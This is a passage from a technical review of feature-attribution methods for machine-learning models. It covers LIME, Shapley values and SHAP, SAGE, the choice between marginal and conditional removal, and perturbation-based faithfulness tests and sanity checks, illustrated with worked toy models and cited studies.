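Σ over S of π(S) · (b0 + Σ over i in S of bi − v(S))² + penalty.

The weight π(S) determines how much each altered input counts, and the penalty usually pushes small coefficients to 0. For images, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, then greys out whole patches. For models A and B at (2, 2), with 0 as the replacement value, the logit is a sum of separate contributions from x1 and x2, so the linear fit is exact and, without a penalty, the scores are again (6, 0) and (3, 3).

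For tabular data, LIME instead draws a feature's replacement from a distribution that depends on the original value. For a yes-or-no feature, the replacement is always the opposite answer. Covert and colleagues object that this doesn't fully remove the feature, because the replacement still reveals the original value.

They also prove that LIME, without its penalty, includes several other methods as special cases. If only the full set and the sets with one feature missing have any weight, the coefficients equal the effects of removing one feature at a time. If every set has the same weight, they equal the Banzhaf values, which average a feature's effect equally over all sets of the other features. One particular choice, the Shapley kernel, gives the Shapley values:

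π(S) = (d − 1) / (C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)),

where |S| is the number of features in S and C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, a set of one or three features has a weight of 1/4 and a set of two has a weight of 1/8. The formula is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the fit to match the model exactly at both ends.

### Shapley values and SHAP

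The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced his rule in the early 1950s to divide the gains of a joint project among the people who took part. Here the features are the participants and v(S) is what the features in S achieve together. The score of feature i is

score of xi = Σ over S without i of [|S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · (v(S with i) − v(S)).

The bracket in front is the fraction of all d! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. So the score is the average change from adding feature i, taken over all orders.

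For model A at (2, 2) with marginal removal, the steps are as follows.

1. With no features known, the average logit is 0.
2. With only x1 known, the logit is 6. With only x2 known, A still needs a value for x1, and its average is 0, so the logit is 0. With both known it is 6.
3. If x1 arrives first, it adds 6 and x2 adds 0. If x2 arrives first, it adds 0 and x1 adds 6.
4. The averages are 6 for x1 and 0 for x2.

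Model B's logit is 3 with either feature alone and 6 with both, so each feature always adds 3 and the scores are (3, 3).

For model A, conditional removal changes only the logit when x2 alone is known. If x2 is 2, x1 must also be 2, so the logit is 6 instead of 0. Whichever feature is added first then contributes 6 and the other contributes nothing, so the scores are (3, 3). In model B, either feature alone also gives a logit of 6, so its scores are (3, 3) too. The marginal scores correctly show which of the two numbers the program reads, while the conditional scores correctly show how much each reading reveals about the model's output. Two identical thermometers reveal the same amount, so they should get equal conditional scores.

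Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy these four axioms together:

- Efficiency, another name for completeness: the scores add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set of other features get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets 0.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two functions, the scores are the sums of the scores for each.

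The proof of uniqueness takes v as given, so it doesn't help anyone choose between marginal and conditional removal, which both produce a legitimate v. Janzing and colleagues point out how this misleads people about the dummy axiom. Conditional Shapley values satisfy the axiom even though they give x2 a score in model A, which ignores x2. This is possible because the axiom applies to v rather than to the model. Under conditional removal, adding x2 to the empty set raises v from 0 to 6, so x2 isn't a dummy.

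SHAP applies Shapley values to the prediction for a single input. Lundberg and Lee proposed it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), where they also showed that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores. They defined SHAP with conditional removal, but found it hard to compute and approximated it with marginal removal, which is the default in their software. The original version for decision trees, TreeSHAP, removes features in a third way. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training records went each way. Readers therefore need to know which version a paper used to compute its "SHAP values".

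### Sampling and its errors

An exact Shapley calculation needs v for every set of features, which means about a million sets for 20 features and a billion for 30. Sampling programs therefore start with every feature removed, restore the features one at a time in a random order, and record the change in v at each step. They repeat this for n random orders and average each feature's changes. Covert and colleagues prove, for the average-loss version below, that the variance of the result shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The typical error of a feature's score is then σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of its recorded changes, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

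For model A with conditional removal, x1 adds 6 in half of the orders and 0 in the rest, so σ is 3. The typical error is 0.3 after 100 random orders and 0.03 after 10,000. Covert and colleagues suggest stopping when the largest error falls below a set fraction, such as 1 percent, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. This rule works if the features differ in importance, but sampling would practically never stop for our two thermometers, whose true scores are equal.

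Other programs sample sets instead of orders. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, runs the model on the sampled sets and solves LIME's regression with the Shapley kernel. All of these programs also estimate each v(S) from a limited number of replacement values, which adds some more noise.

Drawing more samples doesn't correct for using the wrong kind of removal. If a program approximates conditional replacements with marginal ones, its scores for model A will converge to (6, 0), although the conditional scores are (3, 3). The error bars will still shrink, because they measure only the random part of the error.

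### SAGE

SAGE, which stands for Shapley additive global importance, applies the Shapley formula to the average loss. Covert and colleagues define v(S) as the reduction in loss that the features in S bring about:

v(S) = expected loss of the average prediction − expected loss using only the features in S.

SAGE values add up to the model's total advantage over a constant guess. By the additivity axiom, each one also equals the average of that feature's local Shapley values for the loss. In the SAGE paper's tests, computing it from local values took 100 to 10,000 times as many model runs as sampling the global score directly.

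Suppose the label is Y = 3·x1 + noise, the formulas of A and B serve as predictions of Y, and we measure the squared error. Knowing both thermometers reduces the error by 9, the variance of 3·x1. With conditional removal, either thermometer alone gives the full reduction, so both models get scores of (4.5, 4.5). With marginal removal, A gets (9, 0). For B, the first known thermometer reduces the error by 6.75 and the second by another 2.25, so each thermometer's average over the two orders is 4.5.

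The marginal total of 9 is half of the 18 that permutation gave for x1 in model A. Permutation gives the model a wrong reading, whereas SAGE treats the reading as missing by averaging the predictions over possible readings before it computes the loss. A wrong reading raises the loss twice as much here as a missing one.

SAGE uses the labels, so it can reveal a feature that makes a model's predictions worse. Covert and colleagues tested a model trained on data from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign after shifting the month numbers in the test data by one. The model's accuracy fell, and the SAGE value for "month" fell far below its value on correct data. A score for the logit could have stayed high, because the model still used the month in the same way.

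SAGE is defined using conditional removal, but Covert and colleagues' sampling program draws replacement values from the features' marginal distribution. They acknowledge that this makes the scores reflect less of the information in each feature and more of how the model works. Their guarantee that the estimates converge to the defined values holds only if the replacements come from the correct conditional distribution.

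The dataset also adds uncertainty, which an error bar that covers only the sampling of feature orders leaves out. Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, resampled synthetic datasets 100 times each and checked whether the top SAGE features were the ones that determined the label. For XGBoost, a popular program for decision trees, the top features almost never included all six relevant ones with 100 examples of the rarer class per feature, but usually did with 200.

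### Marginal or conditional removal

| Score | Model A (x1, x2) | Model B (x1, x2) | Both features removed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with 0, at (2, 2) | (6, 0) | (3, 3) | 6 |
| LIME with 0 and no penalty, at (2, 2) | (6, 0) | (3, 3) | 6 |
| Marginal Shapley values, at (2, 2) | (6, 0) | (3, 3) | 6 |
| Conditional Shapley values, at (2, 2) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 6 |
| Permutation, mean squared logit change | (18, 0) | (4.5, 4.5) | 18 |
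| Leaving out and retraining, squared error | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 9 |
| SAGE, marginal removal | (9, 0) | (4.5, 4.5) | 9 |
| SAGE, conditional removal | (4.5, 4.5) | (4.5, 4.5) | 9 |

Researchers have argued for years over which kind of removal is right. Janzing and colleagues defend marginal removal by treating a program's inputs as the causes of its output. Setting x1 by hand doesn't affect the other inputs, so they should keep their usual joint distribution, which is what the marginal formula uses. On this view, KernelSHAP's "approximation" is the right calculation, and Janzing and colleagues warn against trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional distribution.

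Marginal removal runs the model on inputs that never occur, such as a reading of 2 on one thermometer and −1 on the other, and training does not constrain the model's output there. A third model, with logit 13·x1 − 10·x2, agrees with A and B on every record because its weights also sum to 3. At (2, 2) its marginal Shapley values are 26 and −20, and its permutation scores are 338 and 200. Increasing the magnitude of both weights while keeping their sum at 3 can make these scores arbitrarily large without changing any prediction on the data.

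Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, regard scores from such inputs as flawed. They propose three replacements that reduce or eliminate the problem, including a conditional form of model reliance and a method based on knockoffs, which are artificial features that imitate the correlations of the real ones. Calling all such scores flawed seems too strong. The values 26 and −20 accurately describe the third model, and a hospital would want to know that one broken thermometer could shift the model's logit that much. But these values are a poor guide to how the model makes predictions for ordinary patients.

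Covert and colleagues give several reasons for conditional removal. It uses only combinations of values that can occur. It also keeps the reduced model as close as possible, on average, to the full one, so it doesn't exaggerate the damage from losing a feature. And if the full model is the best possible classifier, the reduced one is the best possible classifier for the features that remain. In *Explaining by Removing*, they prove that conditional removal is the only way to extend a model's probabilities to incomplete inputs that obeys the laws of probability for the real data. The proof doesn't establish this for scores of a logit, because an average of logits doesn't generally correspond to an average of probabilities.

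Conditional removal assigns importance to features the model ignores, such as x2 in model A. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) makes this objection to SAGE, and adds that most features end up with some importance, so the list of "important" ones becomes unmanageable. A more basic limit is that the conditional average runs only over inputs that occur in the data, so any two models that agree on all of those inputs must get identical conditional scores. Conditional Shapley values are therefore the same for A, B and the third model.

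Conditional removal is also hard to carry out by averaging over the records that match the remaining features, because hardly any records match when there are continuous measurements or more than a few features. Some researchers instead assume that the data follow a multivariate normal distribution. Others train a network to generate plausible replacements, or train a surrogate, a second model that learns to reproduce the classifier's output when random features are missing. The scores then depend partly on how good the extra model is, and its mistakes are hard to separate from the classifier's behaviour.

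*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which accounts for how the features affect one another. Suppose x2 is a display that copies the sensor x1. Setting x1 to 2 then also sets x2 to 2, but setting x2 doesn't change x1. For model B at (2, 2), setting only x1 brings the logit to 6, while setting only x2 brings it to 3. The scores for x1 and x2 are (4.5, 1.5) for model B and (6, 0) for model A. This method is attractive if the direction of causation is known, but for most datasets nobody knows it for every feature.

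*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the correct way to connect a model to Shapley values as "a source of controversy". Marginal and conditional removal give the same scores when features are independent. When they are not, much of the disagreement is resolved by what Chen and colleagues concluded from the loan and gene examples, that the choice depends on what one wants to know. Anyone who chooses marginal removal should still show how unusual the altered inputs are.

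### Scoring a group

Much of the trouble with models A and B comes from scoring two copies of one measurement separately. Removing both copies together avoids this. If a program shuffles both columns in the same order, so that each record receives both readings from another record, the logit of either model changes by 3·(x − x′), and the mean squared change is 18 for both models. Fisher and colleagues define model reliance for sets of columns as well as single columns, and the calculation is the same.

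The program must apply the same shuffle to both columns. If it shuffles them separately, x1 and x2 no longer match, and model B's score drops to 13.5 while A's stays at 18. The difference again comes from inputs that never occur.

A group's score usually isn't the sum of its members' scores. In model B the two permutation scores add up to 9, but the pair scores 18. When both readings are wrong in the same direction, their errors add up, and the square of the total is larger than the sum of the separate squares. With LOCO, each feature scores 0 on its own and the pair scores 9. Covert and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of removing one feature at a time, since every member of a correlated group can score near zero even if the group as a whole is essential.

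The sum can also be too large. For f = x1·x2 at (1, 1), setting either feature to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The single scores therefore add up to 2, though removing both features lowers the output by only 1. Single scores tend to be too small for features that can replace each other and too large for features that work only in combination. Readers can't tell from the single scores alone which case applies.

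Shapley values extend to groups by treating each group as one participant in the formula. If there is only one group, it receives the whole total, which is why A and B both get 6 for the pair. With several groups, the scores can depend on how the features are grouped. Suppose we add a third thermometer, x3, that always agrees with the other two, and use conditional removal for a record where all three read 2. Any one reading is enough to bring the logit to 6, so each feature gets 2. If we group x1 and x2, there are two participants, each still sufficient alone, so each gets 3. The group's score is therefore 3, although its members' separate scores added up to 4, and x3's score rises from 2 to 3, although the model and the data are unchanged.

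Banzhaf values avoid this problem. Each thermometer gets 1.5, because it adds 6 to the empty set and nothing to the other three sets of features. If x1 and x2 merge, their joint value is 3, the sum of their separate values. Covert and colleagues describe this property as immunity to the merging of players. However, Banzhaf values don't add up to the logit. The values of the three thermometers total 4.5, not 6. This matters to someone who wants to divide a prediction into parts, but someone who expects others to regroup the features may still prefer Banzhaf values.

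A group's marginal Shapley value equals the sum of its members' values if the model is one function of the group plus another function of the remaining features. Models A and B have this form for any grouping, but neural networks rarely do.

Grouping changes the scores, even for features outside the group, so an analyst should fix the groups before computing any scores. Otherwise the analyst could easily try several groupings and keep the one in which a preferred feature scores highest. The grouping should be based on knowledge from outside the model. For example, several columns may record the same quantity at different times, such as pain ratings after an operation, or a set of yes-or-no columns may encode one answer to a multiple-choice question. In an image, the pixels of one object form a natural group if someone has outlined the object in advance. An analyst comparing several models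 should use the same groups for all of them.

Correlation is another reasonable basis for grouping features, but a cutoff doesn't determine the groups by itself. If x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9, and so do x2 and x3, the correlation between x1 and x3 can be as low as 0.62. A cutoff of 0.8 would then put x2 with both x1 and x3, but wouldn't put x1 and x3 together. The analyst has to state in advance how to group features in such cases. Group size also affects the score, because a group of fifty pixels will usually outscore a group of five simply by containing more of the picture.

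Removal scores can miss an effect completely if the group is too small. If the group contains x1 and x2 but not x3, conditional removal and retraining both give it a score of zero, because the third thermometer still shows the temperature. Marginal removal gives the group a score of 6 in models A and B, which use only x1 and x2, but only by running them on records in which the thermometers disagree.

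## Do perturbation tests show that a score describes the model?

Perturbation tests measure a score's faithfulness, the extent to which it describes what the model does. Researchers replace the features that a method scored highly, run the model again and check whether the output changes as the scores suggest. Looking at a heatmap of the scores isn't enough to judge their faithfulness. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared seven methods on a classifier for breast MRI scans. Most of the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, but their perturbation test results differed a lot.

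The tests remove features in the same way as the removal methods do, but they work for scores from any source, including gradients.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test starts from the complete input and works as follows.

1. Rank the features from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature with a reference value and record the output for the class that the model originally predicted.
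3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue until nothing of the original input remains.
4. Average the recorded outputs.

If s is the model's output for that class, usually a probability, and d is the number of features, then

deletion score = (1/d) · Σk s(x without the top k features), with k from 1 to d.

A low score is good, because it means that the output fell early. Insertion runs the other way. It starts from a completely replaced input and restores the features from the top of the ranking, so a high score is good:

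insertion score = (1/d) · Σk s(only the top k features of x).

Each average is the area under a curve that plots the output against the number of features replaced or restored. A common variant, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages the drops in output instead. The control is usually a random order.

Model A has the logit 3·x1. At the input (2, 2), with the logit as the output and 0 as the replacement, removing x1 first gives outputs of 0 and 0, so the deletion score is 0. Removing x2 first gives 6 and then 0, for a score of 3, so the ranking that puts x2 first correctly gets the worse score. For model B, both orders give 3 and then 0, so every ranking gets 1.5. However, the test uses only the order of the relevance scores. For model A, the relevance scores (6, 0) and (3.1, 2.9) therefore get the same result, although the second pair gives nearly half the credit to x2, which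 does not affect model A's output.

For 20 features, a curve also covers only 21 of the roughly one million possible combinations. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, show that the ranking with the best insertion score contains the best set of every size if each of those sets is contained in the next. That condition may not hold. Suppose the output is 10 if x1 and x2 are both present, plus 3 if x3 is present. The best single feature is x3 and the best pair is x1 and x2, so a ranking that starts with the best feature cannot have the best pair as its first two.

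Møller and colleagues train a second network to produce rankings with high insertion scores. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also optimises the insertion curve, but interprets a high score as showing only that the retained pixels are enough to produce the prediction along that particular sequence of images. This does not describe how the network reached its answer on the original image.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

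DeYoung and colleagues proposed two tests in 2020 for rationales, which are sets of words that someone offers as the reason for a model's prediction. For a rationale R,

- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)
- sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone).

High comprehensiveness is good because it means removing R weakens the prediction. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means R alone preserves the prediction. To test relevance scores, researchers take the top k words as R and average both measures over several values of k. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the top one to five tokens in short texts and the top 1 to 5 percent in long ones, and measures the drop in log-probability.

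Infidelity also uses the size of the scores. It treats them as a forecast of how much the output will drop after a random change I to the input, and averages the squared error:

infidelity = E[(Σi φi·Ii − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²],

where φi is the score of feature i. The formula reads each score as an effect per unit of change. For model A, the gradient (3, 0) therefore has an infidelity of 0 for any choice of changes. Gradient times input gives (6, 0) at (2, 2), which forecasts a drop of 12 when x1 goes from 2 to 0, though the real drop is 6. Anyone who applies the formula to contributions has to divide them by the distance from the reference first. A related test, faithfulness correlation, removes random sets of a fixed size and correlates the sum of their scores with the drop in output, so doubling every score makes no difference.

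### Opposite results for the same two explanations

The tests can disagree even on a very simple model. Suppose three features are each 0 or 1, and the output is

s = 6·max(x1, x2) + 2·x3.

Either x1 or x2 alone is enough to produce most of the model's output, and having both adds nothing. At (1, 1, 1) the output is 8. Explanation P gives the Shapley values, (3, 3, 2). Explanation Q gives (6, 0, 2), which credits x1 with the whole maximum, as integrated gradients would if x1 were slightly larger than x2. Both sets of scores add up to 8. The results below use 0 as the replacement value.

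| Test | P: (3, 3, 2) | Q: (6, 0, 2) | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top two features | 6 | 2 | P |
| Sufficiency, top two features | 2 | 0 | Q |
| Deletion score | 3.3 | 4.7 | P |
| Insertion score | 6.7 | 7.3 | Q |
| Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | 6 | 12 | P |

P's top two features are x1 and x2, and Q's are x1 and x3. Removing P's pair lowers the output by 6. Removing Q's pair lowers it less, because x2 duplicates x1 and is still present. When only the top two features are kept, Q's pair gives the full output of 8, while P's pair lacks the contribution of x3.

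Infidelity can rank the same scores differently depending on how many features the test removes at a time. Removing x1, x2 or x3 alone lowers the output by 0, 0 or 2 respectively, so the scores (0, 0, 2) get a perfect infidelity of 0, even though removing x1 and x2 together lowers the output by three quarters. If the test removes two features at a time, the infidelity of those scores is 12, which is worse than P's 6.

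*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a four-feature model and three explanations of it for which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different explanation first. Restoring a feature never lowers this model's output, so these differences in ranking don't depend on the model behaving erratically.

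### Inputs outside the training data

The main objection to perturbation tests is that the output may drop for reasons other than the loss of a feature's information, which the examples so far have assumed to be the cause. A photograph with half its pixels blacked out resembles nothing in the training data, and the output may change for that reason. The earlier model with logit 13·x1 − 10·x2 is an extreme case. Replacing x1 with 0 at (2, 2) takes its logit from 6 to −20, although x2 still carries the same temperature reading.

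Poolpol and colleagues' results show how much the choice of replacement can matter. When they replaced patches with black ones, a random order got a deletion score of 0.355 and Grad-SAM, a method that weights attention maps by gradients, got 0.352, so its map looked worthless. Black patches in any order had apparently been enough to ruin the prediction. When they instead excluded patches from the network's attention computation, which avoids inserting artificial values, the random order got 0.512 and Grad-SAM 0.412. The experiment used only 116 test scans and one network, with an accuracy of 57 percent. The small differences between its two best methods are well within the margin of error, but the new gap between Grad-SAM and a random order is much larger than that.

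In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of replacement also matters in a standard image network. They scored ImageNet photographs with more than 15 methods and repeated the deletion test with different replacements, such as a constant value, noise or shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed sharply with the replacement.

Part of the reason is unrelated to strange inputs and applies even to linear models. For f = 3·x1 + x2 at (1, 5), replacing x2 with 0 changes the output by 5 and replacing x1 with 0 changes it by 3, so x2 should rank first, as it does with gradient times input. If the test instead adds the same amount of noise to either feature, x1 has three times the effect of x2 and should rank first, as it does with the plain gradient. Picard and colleagues generalise this result, showing that the optimal methods for a linear model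 depend on the replacement, so the choice of replacement partly decides which method scores best.

Insertion rankings were more stable in their experiments, but worryingly, this was because methods accumulated 80 percent of their insertion score while the images were still far from normal data. Insertion begins with an image made up entirely of replacement values, and Picard and colleagues conclude that it favours maps that restore a recognisable image in as few steps as possible. The network even confidently assigned a class to most of the images that contained only replacement values.

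For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) raises a separate problem. Two methods may spread their scores differently, so a test that alters the input according to those scores can destroy more information for one method than for the other. The paper corrects for the expected information loss before comparing the methods.

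### Retraining, better replacements and masked training

Hooker and colleagues answered the objection in 2019 with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It replaces the highest-scored features in every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The altered images are therefore ordinary data for the new network. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the highest-scored features held more useful information than random ones. Poolpol and colleagues cite the main ROAR result, that several methods did little better than a random ranking.

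However, ROAR, like leaving out a feature and retraining, tests a different model from the original. In the thermometer example, ROAR would rate x1 a poor choice because a new model can use x2 instead, even though model A's output depends only on x1. The holes that removal leaves can also carry information. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a dog, the new network can learn to recognise the dog-shaped hole. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since comparing ten methods at five levels of removal requires 50 training runs.

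Another reply is to keep the original model and look for better replacement values. In *DocXEval*, a comparison of scoring methods for models that read documents, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) replace a random 10, 25, 40 or 80 percent of the features with each candidate value and keep the candidate that harms the model's performance least. They reason that all the candidates remove information, so any extra harm probably comes from unfamiliar inputs. But a candidate may do little harm because it leaves some of the information in place. Picard and colleagues found this trade-off. None of the existing replacements they tried removed the information well while keeping the images close to normal data, and filling the gaps with a generative model did not solve the problem.

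Their own proposal is to generate a replacement image that sets the activations in the network's penultimate layer to zero. This improves the trade-off, but each network needs its own image, so anyone comparing several networks would be changing the replacement along with the network.

A third possibility is to train the model on altered inputs from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model that the company Guide Labs trained to fill in masked tokens. They argue that replacing a token with the mask token gives the model a familiar input "by construction", because the mask token stands for missing information throughout training. This is a good argument for masks like those used in training, but random masking rarely removes all the most informative words of a passage, so the model has had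 less practice with that pattern.

Masked training makes the test cleaner, but it changes what the model learns and can't help someone who has to explain an existing classifier. If we trained a thermometer model with either reading randomly masked, it would learn to give a logit of 6 from either reading of 2 alone, so removing one thermometer would have no effect. The resulting model would differ from both A and B.

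### How far the tests agree

Saifullah and colleagues compared the tests on 13 scoring methods, eight datasets and four models. They ranked the methods by each test and correlated the rankings, with 1 meaning identical order. The rankings from AOPC, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation agreed strongly. Sensitivity-n, another test that compares summed scores with changes in output, had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with most of the others. Two tests had no correlation with the rest: a version of infidelity that adds random noise to the input, and monotonicity, which checks whether the output moves in one direction as features change in order of relevance.

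Neither infidelity nor monotonicity could distinguish the methods in this setting. Infidelity gave nearly the same value to almost every method, and monotonicity was usually 0 because a single small reversal in the curve fails the test. These two failures therefore don't show that the tests measure some other kind of faithfulness.

The strong agreement also calls for some caution, because Saifullah and colleagues used the same replacement values and feature groups to compute the scores and to test them. Occlusion ranked as the most faithful method overall, but some of its advantage may come from computing its scores with the same kind of replacement that the tests use. Tests that share a replacement value can also agree because its faults affect them in the same way.

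Correlations between tests also depend on how researchers pool the results. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) introduces a test that builds a predictor from the scores and checks how well it reproduces the model's output on new data. The test's correlation with infidelity was only 0.12 across all datasets and models together, but 0.43 within a single combination of dataset, model and data split, which is the setting where someone has to choose a method. Its correlation with the faithfulness correlation metric fell from 0.63 across all the results to 0.45 within a single combination.

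Larger comparisons don't identify a single best method either. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites LATEC, a 2024 benchmark with 17 methods, 20 measures and 7,560 combinations, in which conflicting measures made the rankings unreliable. Agreement between tests isn't enough to determine which one is correct; that requires cases with a known answer, such as data with planted features.

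### Must the use decide which test is right?

Shanklin and colleagues think that much of this disagreement is unavoidable because a relevance score has no definite meaning. A score of 6 might be a forecast of the drop in output, a position in a ranking, or a reason to include the feature in a short list. They divide a test into three parts: the comparisons it makes between original and altered inputs, the rule for assessing each result, and the method for combining the assessments. The tests above differ in these parts as follows.

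| Test | Comparisons | Assessment rule | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Squared error of the forecast drop | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of one size removed | Actual drop paired with summed scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Top features removed | Drop in output | None needed for one set |
| AOPC | Growing sets of top features removed | Drop in output | Mean |
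| Sufficiency | Only top features kept | How little the output drops | None needed for one set |
| Insertion | Growing sets of top features kept | Output | Mean |

They reconstruct eight tests exactly in this form, which supports their view that the tests measure different quantities. More accurate measurement would not make the tests agree, as P and Q show, because every number in that table is already exact. It would if the tests were imperfect measurements of one quantity. ROAR does not fit this form because it changes the model.

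Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of an explanation has to justify the choice of test. They apply this to credit denials in the United States, where the law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values. Their procedure groups related features into factors, divides the score gap between the applicant and an approved reference applicant among these factors, and names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to choosing the denial notice that does best on a weighted form of faithfulness correlation.

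The setting does favour a reference near the approval line. A notice explains why the lender refused an application it could have approved, partly to show applicants where they fell short. Official guidance also gives the example of comparing an applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor.

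The setting doesn't determine how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty and both are present. Changing one would then have no effect, so the notice would list neither.

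Shanklin and colleagues are right that there is no general answer to whether P or Q is more faithful. Suppose columns x1 and x2 both record a characteristic that a lender is not allowed to use. An auditor needs P, because removing only the column that Q credits would leave the output unchanged. Someone who wants the shortest list of facts that still produces the prediction needs Q.

But the purpose determines less than their conclusion suggests. In their own example, it narrows the choice of reference but leaves the treatment of interactions open, and they postpone the assessment rule and the aggregation to later work. A test can also suit its purpose and still be unreliable. An auditor may have good reasons to choose comprehensiveness, but if the output fell only because black patches confused the network, the result gives no information about the removed feature. Shanklin and colleagues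 treat the reliability of a test as a separate question, and it needs separate evidence, such as a comparison with random removal and a repeat with another replacement value. The choice of test, like the choice of feature groups, has to come before the results. Otherwise, a lender could run all eight tests and report the one on which its preferred notice does best.

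## Do the methods find the right features when the answer is known?

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) found that the choice of replacement can decide which method scores better on a perturbation test. It compared two ways of scoring the words in a film review. One deletes a word and records the drop in the output. The other, input marginalisation, averages the output over substitutes suggested by the language model BERT. The deletion method got the better deletion score when the test deleted words (0.42 against 0.47, where lower is better), but input marginalisation did better when the test used BERT's substitutes (0.49 against 0.51).

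Researchers can avoid this problem by designing tests where they know part of the right answer. For example, they can destroy what a network has learned and see if the relevance scores change, build images in which only one part determines the label, or generate data from a formula.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map that describes a trained network should change if random numbers replace the network's weights. They randomised the weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original by rank correlation. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

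The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, and their maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. These maps looked like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's layers. After several blocks of layers had been randomised, the outline of a photographed bird was still visible in the score maps, and the absolute scores still correlated with the original ones. But the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. With a black reference, both methods give black pixels a score of 0 whatever the weights, and bright pixels tend to keep large scores. This alone can make maps from two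 unrelated networks look similar.

Passing the check is weak evidence that a method is correct. Suppose a faulty program swaps the gradients of the two features, so that model A, with logit 3·x1, gets the scores (0, 3). These scores change with the weights, so the program passes, but it assigns the entire score to the feature that A ignores. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the check to a transformer that classifies images and finds low correlations between the maps before and after randomisation. It concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", which the check cannot establish.

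A failure can also be hard to interpret because the result depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that in a picture of a single digit on a black background, a correct map and an edge detector's map look alike because both mark the digit. The paper instead used images with several objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one model to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these images. Guided backpropagation's maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from a random network's maps.

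Pham and colleagues ran a version of the check on text classifiers built from BERT, randomising only the final layer. Input marginalisation gave some words a score close to 0 whatever the classifier's weights. In the phrase "hot air balloons", for example, BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, so the substitute is almost always the original word and the classifier's output barely changes. This affects many words, since BERT predicted the missing word correctly 49 to 65 percent of the time in three datasets. The two thermometers had the same problem under conditional removal.

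On average, randomisation changed the size of the deletion scores about 1.5 times as much as the size of the marginalisation scores. On film reviews, the deletion scores also changed sign more often, in 71 percent of cases compared with 62 percent for the marginalisation scores. The sign comparison is less convincing, because unrelated signs would differ only about half the time.

### Images with one informative part

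Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset called BlockMNIST, in which each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other contains a square pattern unrelated to the label.

A fully connected network and a convolutional one both classified 99.99 percent of new images correctly. Blanking out the pattern left the predicted class unchanged in almost every image. A good map should therefore highlight only the digit, but the gradient also highlighted the block containing the pattern.

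As a control, Shah and colleagues trained new networks on images that always had the digit on top. For these networks, the gradient highlighted the digit and not the pattern. They argue that if the digit can appear in either position, a network has to respond to digits in both, so its gradient is large in both. They call this feature leakage, because a map for one image shows where the informative features are in other images.

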